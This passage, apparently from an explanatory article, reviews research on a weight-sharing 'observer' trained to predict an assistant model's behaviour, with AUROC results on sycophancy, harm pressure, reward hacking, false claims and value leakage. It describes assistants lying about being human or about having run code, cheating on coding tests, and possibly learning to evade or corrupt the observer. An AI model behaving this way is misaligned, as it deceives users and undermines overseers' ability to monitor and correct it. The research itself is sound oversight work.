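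The other questions came from a method that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) developed in *Would this change your answer?* An AI investigator searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The investigator's explanation could be wrong, but anyone can measure the effect of the edit.

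The observer sees the original conversation and a description of an edit, and gives a probability p that the assistant will show the behaviour afterwards. The researchers sample ten replies to the edited prompt. If k of them show the behaviour, then

y = (k + ½) / 11

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

If two of the ten replies show the behaviour, y is about 0.23. The observer then gets a reward of 0.999 for an estimate of 20% and 0.67 for an estimate of 80%. It does best by giving a probability that matches how often the behaviour occurs, instead of guessing yes or no.

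#### Keeping the assistant the same

Training the observer also changes the assistant, because they share weights. If the assistant changed too much, the observer would have learned to describe a model that no longer existed. To limit this, the researchers used on-policy distillation in both stages. The retrained assistant writes replies to ordinary prompts, and training moves its probabilities for each token back towards those of the original model.

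This largely preserved the assistant's abilities. When it answered without reasoning, its score fell from 66.8% to 64.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but rose from 77.3% to 82.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its replies changed more. On a sample of the prompts used for predicting behaviour, their median length fell from 178 words to 140, and many contained little more than the answer.

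### Results on five kinds of misbehaviour

The researchers tested the observer on kinds of task that it had not trained on:

- Sycophancy: would the assistant have judged a moral dilemma differently if the user hadn't given an opinion? (1,500 cases)
- Harm pressure: did the assistant give the answer it believed when the user mentioned a dangerous purpose? (146 cases)
- Reward hacking: is a proposed action an attempt to cheat on a coding task whose tests no honest solution can pass? (40 cases)
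- False claims: did the assistant lie about being human or about having run code? (400 cases, from a collection called WeirdChat)
- Value leakage: would a bet on the answer, with money going to a good or bad cause, shift the assistant's estimate of something like the number of spots on all the world's giraffes? (262 cases)

The table shows each method's average AUROC across the five tests. For every method except the honest-persona prompt, which adds its own instructions, the researchers asked the model a simple question and had it answer without reasoning. They scored the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers.

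| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Honesty training with an honest-persona prompt | 0.884 |
| Observer training applied to the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model (GLM-5.3) reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

The honesty training used Wang and colleagues' method of training on unrelated confessions. With the persona prompt, the honesty-trained model roughly equalled the observer on four of the five tests, where both averaged about 0.91. The difference on one of these, reward hacking (0.985 against 0.965), means little with only 40 cases. The observer's lead came from the fifth test, value leakage, where it scored 0.890 and the honesty-trained model scored 0.767. That test asks how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's replies, much like the questions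 used in the observer's reinforcement learning. The comparison favours honesty training in one way, because the researchers reported the best of nine training runs as measured on these same tests.

Giving the observer its own role seemed to help, since the same kind of training in the assistant's role reached only 0.877. But the second stage also differed, because the assistant's version had no multiple-choice questions and no distillation during reinforcement learning.

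Reasoning made the observer less accurate. After supervised training, it scored 0.904 without reasoning and 0.719 with it. The researchers suspect that the answer format is mostly responsible for the drop, because a stated percentage is coarser than the model's underlying probabilities. Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the length of the observer's reasoning and raised its score with reasoning to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822 with reasoning. This second stage contributed little to the main result, since supervised training alone had already produced the higher score.

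#### The assistant became easier to monitor

The researchers then repeated the tests with new replies from the retrained assistant. Every other method improved on average. The score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, almost equal to the observer's 0.899, so investigators now gained little by using the separate role instead.

It isn't clear why this happened. The assistant's misbehaviour may have become more obvious in its replies, but GLM-5.3, which reads only the text, improved only from 0.828 to 0.848. The assistant may have picked up some of the observer's skill at describing it. Its activations may also have become easier to read. On sycophancy, an activation oracle's score rose from 0.638 to 0.829 after observer training but stayed at 0.639 after honesty training. These scores come from different sets of replies, so changes in the test cases could explain part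 of the difference.

The assistant could also influence the observer. If later training made the assistant deceptive, it might corrupt the observer too. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

### What sharing weights contributes

To test whether the observer benefited from sharing the assistant's weights, the researchers trained two larger outside models on the same supervised data about Qwen. Inkling-Small reached a mean AUROC of 0.684 and Nemotron 3 Super reached 0.647, compared with the observer's 0.907. (An appendix gives 0.663 for Inkling-Small's best run.) The researchers interpret the gap between the observer and the outside models as evidence of privileged access.

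The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of sharing weights. GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without any observer training, so the two outside models did much worse than an outsider can do by reading the text. They did particularly badly on false claims, where the evidence is often obvious, as when the assistant tells another player in an online game that it is "a real, flesh-and-blood player". GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on false claims, while neither trained outsider exceeded 0.63 in any of the runs in the appendix. Lack of access to Qwen's internals can't explain that failure. The training may have transferred badly to these models, or failed to teach them to answer reliably in the required format. On harm pressure, one run of Inkling-Small scored 0.851, above the observer's 0.814.

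A separate test gives better evidence that being the same model helps. Each method saw only a user's message and answered multiple-choice questions about the reply the assistant would give. The reply didn't exist yet, so none of them could have read the answer in the text. The observer got 63% right, GLM-5.3 got 48% and a trained outside model got 43%. Even without training, the assistant got 58% right about itself. An activation oracle did best at 71%, although its training had included predicting Qwen's replies. So the activations contained information about the reply that the observer didn't use.

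Karvonen and colleagues ran a more balanced comparison and found no privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using data about themselves and about each other. In both cases, the other model predicted a model's behaviour as well as that model did itself. Training in both directions guards against one model being better at learning the task. The observer study lacks this check because nobody trained Qwen3.6-27B to observe Inkling-Small.

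These results don't necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues. To predict the effect of removing a hint, a model only has to work out its answer to a multiple-choice question without the hint. Predicting how a reworded paragraph would change a long reply may be too hard for a model to do by simulating its own response. It would then depend on general patterns that an outsider can learn equally well.

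Reading activations didn't help with these predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Claude did no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Similarly, investigators might find both "every employee is named John Smith" and "test" in the payroll agent's activations without learning whether suspecting a test affected what the agent did.

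*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests testing the observer's access by changing the assistant's activations directly, but doesn't report any such experiment.

### Behaviour as a substitute for belief

The harm-pressure test measures whether the assistant said what it believed, but the researchers had to infer the belief from its answers. They first asked each question neutrally and kept it only if at least 12 of 15 replies agreed. They then added a harmful purpose and labelled the new answer a lie if at least four of five replies differed from the neutral one. Only 73 of about 4,000 combinations of question and purpose met this standard.

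In one of these cases, the question was which solvents have a flash point above −4°C. The assistant normally chose one option but chose another when the user said they were designing a deadly weapon. It may have known the answer and withheld it. Or the mention of a weapon may have disrupted its recall or changed what it took to be true, as telling Gemini that it was Qwen seems to have done. An observer that had learned only that harmful purposes change the assistant's answers would get the same credit in all of these cases.

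One observer might predict the assistant's behaviour from what the assistant takes to be true, while another might know only how it tends to behave. If both predict every sampled reply correctly, the reward can't favour the first, as with the direct translator and the human simulator. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues suggests that more feedback on behaviour wouldn't guarantee the right observer.

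Checking predictions against behaviour still has an advantage over asking people to label the truth. People can check whether the vault agent sends guards when the motor logs show a swap, and whether it still does so when the camera shows the diamond in place, without knowing where the diamond is. An observer that tracked where the agent believes the diamond is could answer many such questions without learning each pattern separately. So training on varied edits might favour an observer that represents the agent's beliefs, though the study didn't test whether its observer does.

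The tests also covered only one model, with its reasoning switched off, and only questions with a few fixed answers. They didn't include models trained to pursue hidden objectives, or check the accuracy of the observer's longer explanations. The observer's answers are hardest to check when they concern beliefs that make no difference to behaviour. If the payroll agent repairs the software in the same way whether or not it thinks the job is a test, sampling its behaviour can't show whether the observer is right about what the agent thinks.
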